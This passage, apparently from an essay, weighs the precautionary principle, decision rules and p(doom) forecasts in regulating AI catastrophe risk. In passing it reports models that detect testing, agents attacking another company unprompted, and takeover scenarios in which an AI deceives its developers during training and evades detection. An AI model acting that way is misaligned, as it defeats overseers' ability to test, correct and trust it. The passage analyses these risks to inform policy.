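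The Charter's rule would stop almost every new technology, because nobody fully understands the effects of something people have not yet used. Principle 15 only stops governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay. They may still decline to act because a harm is too small or a measure too expensive. The principle is a good answer to critics who want proof of an AI catastrophe before anyone spends money on preventing one. It is less useful to someone whose only premise is that nobody can rule a catastrophe out, because it applies only where there is already a threat.

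### How little evidence is enough

European judges have had to decide what counts as a threat. In 1998 the Council of the European Union stopped allowing farmers to add four antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. The Danish authorities feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines ineffective.

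The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition did not support the ban. It found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread this way, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. The Council banned the additive anyway, and Pfizer sued.

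The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that regulators do not have to prove that a risk is real, but the judges would not let them take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or rely on "mere conjecture". Regulators must first obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the available data allow. If they then reject the experts' advice, they must give reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard. Politicians must decide how much risk society should accept, because scientists have no democratic mandate to do so.

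The evidence against virginiamycin was incomplete but specific. Doctors around the world had seen antibiotic-resistant bacteria, three studies linked the feed additives to resistance in people, and resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it has spread. The Council also limited its response, banning the drugs only as growth promoters and describing the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider as new research came in.

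In a ruling available on the legal database Lexploria, an EU court explains that "zero risk" cannot exist, so the precautionary principle can apply only to a risk that rests on more than unconfirmed hypotheses. This requirement is sensible because, if being unable to rule out harm were enough, every product on the market would meet the principle's standard of evidence, and regulators could ban whatever they liked. The claim that AI catastrophe cannot be ruled out would therefore not justify regulation in this court without further evidence.

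The evidence need not include a probability, although EU judges have sometimes favoured a quantitative test. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle* (2020) examines challenges to regulations for protecting people too little. It concludes that the Court has followed a quantitative threshold approach, which is legally sound but does not fully serve the principle's purpose. The approach would suit AI poorly because nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe and compare it with a permitted level.

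### Does AI catastrophe qualify?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from a claim close to the first premise of the AI argument. Most experts who warn of extinction, they write, claim only that the risk is unclear and so cannot be discounted, not that extinction is likely.

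Druzin and his co-authors derive the duty from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. Druzin and his co-authors think AI meets this standard and that waiting for proof could be fatal. They quote a diplomat from Vanuatu who said in 1991 that "the proof, we fear, will kill us" when arguing, on behalf of small island states, for early action on climate change.

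Much of their evidence is expert opinion. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The judges in the Pfizer case would have wanted to know what the researchers based this on. Since then the evidence has become more specific. The *International AI Safety Report* independently reviews the science, researchers have found models that detect when someone is testing them, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being asked to.

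This is probably enough for a measure against large cyberattacks by AI agents to pass the Pfizer test. Extinction is a harder case, because the evidence covers only the first few steps towards it, and the later ones depend on arguments such as Bostrom's about the goals a superintelligent machine would have. The Council did not have evidence for every step in the antibiotics case either, and the judges gave it broad discretion. But doctors had already seen resistant infections, while nobody has seen an AI system hold on to power against determined human opposition. A regulator who wanted to cite extinction would be wise to commission the kind of assessment the judges described, and to explain which steps rest on experiments and which on theory.

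The claim that states have a duty is weaker. The Pfizer judges allowed a ban but did not order one. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's legal status is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read it as reversing the burden of proof. Human rights law also binds states, not the companies that build AI. Even if the duty exists, a government might be able to fulfil it by assessing the risk and sharing information with other governments.

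The law better supports the more modest view that precaution can justify a restriction when someone challenges it. If a country kept a foreign AI model off its market and faced a trade complaint, it could cite a 2001 WTO ruling on asbestos, which lets governments rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". Its case would not fail just because many scientists doubted the danger.

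Druzin and colleagues also want to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. The World Charter for Nature has the same rule, and no developer could satisfy it.

### Planning for the worst case

Some philosophers have tried to make the principle precise with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends this rule for AI. Maximin needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. But always following it would lead to terrible decisions. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, since 6 is better than 5, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

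The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that precaution should take the form of maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, they are:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
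3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. All the outcomes considered are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where people give up money they will hardly miss to avoid a ruinous loss. He also applies the principle to climate change, where he thinks people who disagree about precautions really disagree about whether the principle's conditions hold.

The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition for AI to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasters' estimates as a basis for policy, thereby help to show that it holds. An advocate who trusts the estimates, on the other hand, has no need of maximin and can compare expected losses instead. (People may also know enough to give a range of probabilities, and other rules exist for that case.)

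The condition that outcomes be realistic rules out teapots and hidden civilisations. David Resnik, another philosopher who defends a form of the principle, says a threat is plausible only if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a fit with established knowledge or an analogy with past cases. He thinks a plausible threat can still be extremely unlikely. Extinction from AI can reasonably count as realistic in this sense for those who accept the mechanism Bostrom describes, but not for those who think superintelligence is impossible. This is the same disagreement that divided people over the first premise, and maximin doesn't settle it.

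Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but maximin only makes sense if the worst outcome of the precaution is acceptable. If a worldwide ban on advanced AI led to a war between nuclear powers over its enforcement, hundreds of millions of people could die. The ban would still be the right choice under maximin, because even such a war is less bad than extinction, but it would no longer guarantee the safe minimum that makes insurance attractive.

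A further problem arises when a precaution might fail. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. People could add iron acetate, a chemical that would do some harm to animals drinking the water. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would save the lake, the lake would recover without it, or the lake will die either way. Hansson scores the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

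| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome of adding the chemical is a dead lake and sick animals, for a total of −17. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Hansson accepts this and regards it as the precautionary choice.

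The same reasoning applies to most measures against AI catastrophe. Amodei grants that no choice can reduce the risk to zero. The worst outcome with a safety test is therefore that humanity pays for the test and dies out anyway, which is no better than dying out without it. Taken literally, maximin gives no reason to adopt any measure that might fail. Gardiner's condition about realistic outcomes avoids this problem only for a measure so effective that extinction from AI stops being realistic. A ban that every country obeyed might qualify, but testing, monitoring and disclosure would not.

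Minimax regret, a related rule, works better for the lake. It measures how far each result falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. That shortfall is 5 points for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so the rule selects adding the chemical. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer it as a reading of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. To use it for AI, someone would have to put numbers on those benefits and on extinction.

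### What delay would cost

Gardiner's requirement that people care little about the gains they give up is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Advocates of faster development expect AI to bring cures, economic growth and protection from other dangers. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, is now one of them.

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligent AI could cure most of what kills them, including old age. Other writers have compared building such an AI to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation, but will die fairly soon without it.

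He begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

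which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the figure on the left would be 60 instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

Developers can also delay launch to make the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, waiting is most worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If progress is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch. If there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Under most of his assumptions, the best delay is less than ten years, though discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year makes it longer. He favours moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

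About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. Suppose that superintelligence would end all these deaths on the day of its launch, which is far too generous an assumption. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.8 percentage points. Delay looks worse in Bostrom's model because it assumes that people face the same risk of death every year. For them to live another 40 years on average, that risk has to be 2.5 percent a year, about three times the real death rate.

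In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and prevent the roughly 620 million deaths expected over the next ten years, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 8 percentage points to save as many lives on average. That is most of the risk for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, but only about a sixth of it for someone who puts the chance at 50 percent.

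Bostrom deliberately leaves people who have not been born yet out of these calculations. He notes his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be justified if future generations count, because losing a few years is trivial compared with losing the future. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that working out the best date all things considered would mean taking other important factors into account.

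The calculation has odd results even for people alive today. One reader noticed that it treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain. By that reasoning, it would be acceptable to kill nearly eight billion people so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Another objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that ordinary people want things besides a longer life, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. The reply was that although concern for one's children favours waiting, concern for one's parents favours hurrying.

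Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and so is in an age group that a long delay would hurt. A more cautious calculation in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. The paper describes all such numbers as very speculative. The highest acceptable risk in these models ranges from a few percent to 97 percent, depending mainly on whose interests count and how much longer AI would let people live.

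Many people would care a great deal about the gains from AI, whether or not Bostrom's figures are right. A patient with a fatal disease has far more to lose from a ban than a healthy student does. A ban therefore fails Gardiner's requirement unless AI's promised benefits turn out to be small. A two-month safety test sacrifices so little that it easily meets the requirement, but it cannot guarantee that a catastrophe won't happen. Maximin can therefore justify very little about AI, because the measures that might guarantee safety sacrifice too much to meet the requirement. Testing can still be an excellent idea, but the case for it has to be that it makes catastrophe less likely.

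### When precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He considers a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. For example, releasing an AI model could help a terrorist make a virus, but withholding it could delay a vaccine.

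Limiting the principle to catastrophes does not remove the difficulty. Manson examined a version that requires a remedy whenever there is a mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe. An opponent need only describe how the remedy might also cause one. A worldwide ban on AI could lead to a nuclear war, or leave humanity defenceless against a pandemic that AI would have stopped. Nobody can rule out either outcome, so a rule based on mere possibility would forbid the ban as well as the AI.

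Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. The economist Alan Randall points out that the objection works only if any risk at all triggers the principle and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal, which they usually are not. Banning asbestos cost money, but nobody had serious grounds to fear that the ban would kill as many people as asbestos did. The balance is less obvious with AI, because the people who fear the technology and those who want it sooner both claim to be preventing an enormous number of deaths.

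Sunstein also thinks that weak versions such as Rio's are trivial, since everyone already agrees that governments needn't wait for absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees. He reads the weak version as forbidding people to use any decision-making method that would keep them from acting just because they are uncertain. An agency that considers only cost-benefit analyses with well-established probabilities, for example, will never act on a danger whose probability isn't well established, however serious it is. Newsom's veto of California's AI safety bill suggests that not everyone accepts even the weak version.

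Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) deals with the stronger versions of the principle by requiring that a precaution be proportional to the plausibility and severity of the threat. This involves two tests. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if no cheaper consistent precaution would work.

The consistency test is useful because some measures against AI catastrophe pass it more easily than others. Suppose a rule restricts any activity that could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. If the rule covers AI development, it must also be applied to each remedy. A law on incident reports has no plausible way to cause a catastrophe, so the rule can support one without contradiction. A ban enforced by military threats could plausibly cause a catastrophe, because historians and strategists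 know a great deal about how threats lead to war. A long pause in one country is an intermediate case that depends on how dangerous it would be for a rival to take the lead.

An advocate of a ban could set a stricter knowledge condition, one that extinction from AI meets but a war over enforcing the ban does not. That would take more evidence about AI, and perhaps a treaty designed to make war less likely. Likewise, opponents who dismiss extinction from AI as speculation can't object that a ban might keep humanity from finding a cure for some future plague, since that is also speculation.

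Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which they cannot assign a probability, he thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Regulators should then choose the least costly way to achieve it. Druzin and colleagues point out that opponents of AI regulation often cite his attack on precaution but overlook this exception. They conclude that his principle would justify regulating AI to prevent extinction.

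The precautionary principle supports some regulation, but not every measure, because either taking a measure or forgoing it may lead to catastrophe, and a precaution against one danger can increase another. Choosing the least costly measure also doesn't establish that it is worth taking. If two testing programmes would make AI equally safe and one costs half as much, a regulator should choose the cheaper one. But to know whether even that programme is worth its price, the regulator has to compare its costs with its benefits, which requires at least a rough idea of how probable a catastrophe is.

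### One release at a time

Even a well-formulated rule can give opposite answers depending on what people apply it to. The philosopher Johanna Thoma identified this problem in *Time for Caution*. Suppose a rule forbids any decision that carries more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and every new AI model adds a risk of 0.01 percent. A regulator who judges each release separately will approve them all. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 releases leads to a catastrophe is

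1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent.

A regulator who applied the same rule to the whole series would forbid it.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies the precautionary principle to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. A single model adds only a tiny risk and may bring considerable benefits, so the principle will probably favour releasing it, but it will probably favour caution when applied to all future models together. The principle gives no basis for choosing whether a government should consider one model or all of them. It is also impossible to identify the release that goes too far, because the threshold is vague and one more model never seems to make a difference. Vredenburgh expects politicians to focus on the short term, judging by how they have handled climate change.

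The problem is worse when the danger builds up without any visible sign. Vredenburgh borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between a sudden AI catastrophe and one that develops as AI gradually weakens the systems people depend on. Banks weakened in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis. For decades they held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures to alarm regulators. Then a shock brought many of them down together. After the crisis, stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a shock, became an important tool for central banks. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for societies that rely on AI.

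She also doubts that governments can count on a warning. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on dangerous AI. But a system that weakens gradually may produce no such accident until it is too late. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope that an accident would prompt a ban would be sacrificing the victims for everyone else's benefit.

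The scope problem comes from ignoring risks below a fixed threshold. A comparison of expected losses counts those risks too. At $10 million for each American life, a 0.01 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of about $330 billion, so a developer would have to show that its model was worth at least that much, and most models would fail that test. But this calculation requires a probability of extinction for each release, and people turn to the precautionary principle because they don't have one.

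Radiation regulators avoid the problem by limiting total exposure. A hospital worker wears a badge that adds up every exposure, and the law limits the yearly dose, so nobody has to decide whether one more X-ray is acceptable on its own. A government could likewise limit the combined risk from all AI releases. With a limit of 1 percent for 1,000 releases, each could add only about 0.001 percent, a tenth of what the separate decisions allowed. Companies would compete for shares of the limit, and some would try to pass off a new model as a series of small updates.

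No device measures AI risk the way a badge measures radiation exposure, however, and the risks of separate releases do not simply add up. If a hundred similar models have done no harm, the next one like them is probably safer than the first seemed. The total risk from 1,000 releases may then be well below the 9.5 percent that would result if each carried an independent risk of 1 in 10,000. But the record of weaker models provides little evidence about a model with much greater abilities. A limit on total risk would therefore have to count a large increase in ability as a greater risk than a minor update, even though nobody knows how much greater.

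## Acting on probabilities that nobody can ground

Many researchers and executives have given personal estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom). But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Some people also use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said in that interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Both remarks can be right only if an estimate can be useful without a method for calculating it.

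### The case against the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are useless for public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for a way a forecaster could convince a sceptic of such an estimate, and find none that works.

Insurers predict a driver's chance of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

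Astronomers can use theory and their observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a much larger one should happen, and how large it would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. With AI, the unknowns are future inventions and political decisions, which nobody knows how to model in this way.

Even plentiful data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, takes a curve that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone. The result is a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because a slight bend in the curve beyond the largest recorded attacks would make it a thousand times smaller.

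People might still trust a forecaster who had often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an example of two forecasters, F and G, who predict events of every degree of likelihood. F always knows the true probability. G knows it too but never goes below 1 percent, and so gives 1 percent to an event whose real chance is one in a million. F is clearly better. But to have a 95 percent chance of seeing F outscore G, someone would have to check about 100 million forecasts from each of them. (This assumes the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises forecasters who gave a low probability to something that then happened. With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.)

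The number is so large partly because F and G predict different events, so luck hides the small difference in their skill. If they predicted the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every event had a true chance of 1 in 1,000, even a thousand forecasts would probably show that G's estimates were too high, because G would expect ten of the events to happen and only about one would. But nobody can collect a thousand cases comparable to extinction, and a forecaster who is good at predicting floods or bank failures may be no good at predicting what a superintelligent machine would do.

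A single forecast is also hard to refute. If someone gives extinction a 10 percent chance and the decade passes safely, they can fairly say they expected this. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the same demand for testable claims as Andreessen.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high as well as unfounded. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they aren't enough to determine how much to lower the estimates.

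### What forecasters have said

The most elaborate forecasting exercise on the subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit organisation, brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They spent months forecasting and trying to change each other's minds. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

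| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers offered money for persuading others but reported that few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if anyone's figures deserved some trust, it was the superforecasters', because in other fields training in forecasting has led to better predictions than subject expertise has.

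By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. But the people who did best on the resolved questions were no more and no less worried about extinction than the rest, so short-term accuracy has not yet shown whose long-term estimates to believe.

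The most recent surveys asked about other outcomes. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the question. The median AI expert put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1 percent and 2.4 percent. These figures come from *Bloomberg*, a summary of a Bloomberg article by the Greek site Insider.gr. Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid progress in AI.

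Another survey, conducted by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024, was published in September 2026. The median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power at 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

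None of these figures can be compared directly with the tournament's 3 percent. Extinction would also kill more than 10 percent of people, so an expert who gives deaths on that scale a 5 percent chance cannot consistently give extinction a higher one. The 272 experts who rated AI risks for researchers at MIT used a much broader definition of catastrophe, which also included losses of more than $100 billion, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030.

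The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which titotal describes, college graduates gave a median 2 percent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The researchers then told them that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000 and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The new median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. At least one of these answers is far off, and it is hard to see why either should guide policy.

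Experts have thought about the question for longer, but they are also deeply divided. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others see future AI as an agent that may escape control. An average of the two views would describe neither group's beliefs.

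### Why people use the numbers anyway

Defenders of forecasting answer that the alternatives to numbers are worse. One person may use "unlikely" for a chance of 1 in 5 and another for 1 in 1,000, and they may not notice that they disagree. Governments also have to judge other dangers that lack a good reference class, such as a war turning nuclear.

Changes in an estimate can be informative too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators still predicted that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Those forecasters could react to troop movements, and forecasters of AI risk can react to events such as the attack on Hugging Face. If people also forecast the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, they can learn who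 understands the subject while there is still time to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research, but they call the way people use it a "charade". Experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower.

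But a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose it turns down the measure from the earlier example, which costs $100 billion, removes a tenth of the risk and is worth taking if the risk is above 0.03 percent. If the government accepts the other figures, it is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It may not have to give the public an exact estimate, but it should explain why it thinks the risk is above or below the threshold.

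### Does it help to split the guess?

Building an estimate from smaller ones can make it easier to check. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so.

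The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four probabilities, each of which is the chance that one way of surviving fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each is 50 percent, the answer is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 percent.

Other assumptions give very different answers. The table's middle columns show the chance that each way of surviving works if the earlier ones have failed.

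| View | Scientific barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Detection | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist about each way of surviving, but their final answers differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and his co-authors think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 percent. They argue that a ban would need the whole world to agree and that no safety mechanism is perfectly reliable. These arguments are about individual ways of surviving, and multiplying the probabilities adds nothing to them. The final estimate also covers several thousand years and counts a permanent loss of human autonomy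 as destruction, so it isn't comparable with a forecast of extinction by 2100.

The way people divide up the problem also affects the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the probability p₁ that AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives, the probability p₂ that it then takes over, the probability p₃ that its goals are bad for people, and the probability p₄ that an AI with good goals still can't be corrected. This gives

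p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, doom has a probability of 18.75 percent, three times the figure from the survival stories. Adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50 percent chance of working, cuts that figure from 6.25 percent to about 3 percent. If someone assigns 50 percent to every step because they have no idea, their estimate depends on the number of steps.

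People can also easily overlook how the steps in a long chain are connected. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. The survival stories allow for such connections, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have failed, but people have to take that assumption seriously when they make their estimates. If an AI's goals turned out badly because it had deceived its developers during training, it would probably evade detection too. Raising the last chance of failure from 50 to 90 percent raises the total from 6.25 to 11.25 percent.

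A single chain can also leave things out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that multiplying one universal list of factors hides the differences between mechanisms. The paper separately counts the possibility that people gradually and permanently lose power without any catastrophe.

Splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate only if people know the parts well enough. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. Splitting is then worthwhile if a direct guess would be wrong by a factor of ten, but not if it would be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors all go the same way, because the forecaster is too pessimistic about every part, the product will be wrong by a factor of 16.

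Splitting a forecast into steps is more reliably useful for finding out where people disagree. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people about six steps towards a catastrophe. The self-described experts mostly gave similar answers to the group as a whole. But when asked how likely an AI that misused its power would be to disempower nearly all of humanity, they averaged 76 percent, compared with 57 percent for the whole group. People who want to settle the argument should therefore study whether humans could contain such a system.

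### Why the mean matters

A person who can't settle on one estimate of the risk may still be able to divide their credence between several. Suppose someone has a credence of 90 percent that the risk is 0.01 percent, and a credence of 10 percent that it is 10 percent. The mean is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1 percent.

To calculate an expected loss, they should use this 1 percent, even though they are sure it is not the true risk. Imagine a thousand islands, each with a volcano. The chance of an eruption this century is 1 in 10,000 on 900 of them and 1 in 10 on the other 100, and nobody can tell which islands are which. About ten volcanoes will erupt. An insurer covering all the islands has to charge enough for a 1 percent risk on each. If it charged for the most common risk, 1 in 10,000, it would go bankrupt.

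The person in the example should take the $100 billion measure even though they are 90 percent sure that the risk is below the 0.03 percent threshold, because the mean is more than thirty times the threshold. Almost all of the mean comes from the one-in-ten credence that the risk is high. If that credence were 1 percent, the mean would be about 0.11 percent, still above the threshold. If it were 0.1 percent, the mean would be 0.02 percent and the measure would not be worth its cost. A sceptic's case against the measure therefore depends on how confidently they can reject the high estimates.

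Bates argues that "means are misleading" when people multiply uncertain probabilities. Multiplying the average answers to the six survey questions gives a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates instead had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each question, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Low results are common because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers cannot offset it since no answer can exceed 100 percent.

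The essay's main figure is the geometric mean of these results, 1.6 percent. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so small numbers pull it down strongly. Bates uses Scott Alexander's analogy of God tossing a coin to decide whether to create ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but an empty sky should surprise nobody, because the chance of no civilisations is one half.

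This shows that a mean can badly describe the world we are likely to live in, but not that it is a bad guide to action. For the person who is 90 percent confident in the lower risk, the geometric mean is only 0.02 percent, which is below the threshold. A government that relied on it would reject the measure and make the same mistake as the bankrupt insurer. Bates doesn't draw that conclusion. The essay says that most precautions that were worthwhile before will remain so, and that even 1.6 percent is too high for comfort.

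Bates acknowledges another weakness of the simulation, which is that it picks the answers separately and so ignores any connection between them. Field's two clusters suggest that a person who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others. Suppose half of the people asked give 90 percent to each of two steps, and the other half give 10 percent to each. The average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a total risk of 25 percent. But the pessimists put the total risk at 81 percent and the optimists put it at 1 percent, so the mean of their estimates is 41 percent.

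Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates are inflated partly because forecasting contests reward people who are unsure for reporting the mean of their credences, which can be much higher than the median. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to say what will probably happen, but a government calculating expected losses should use the mean.

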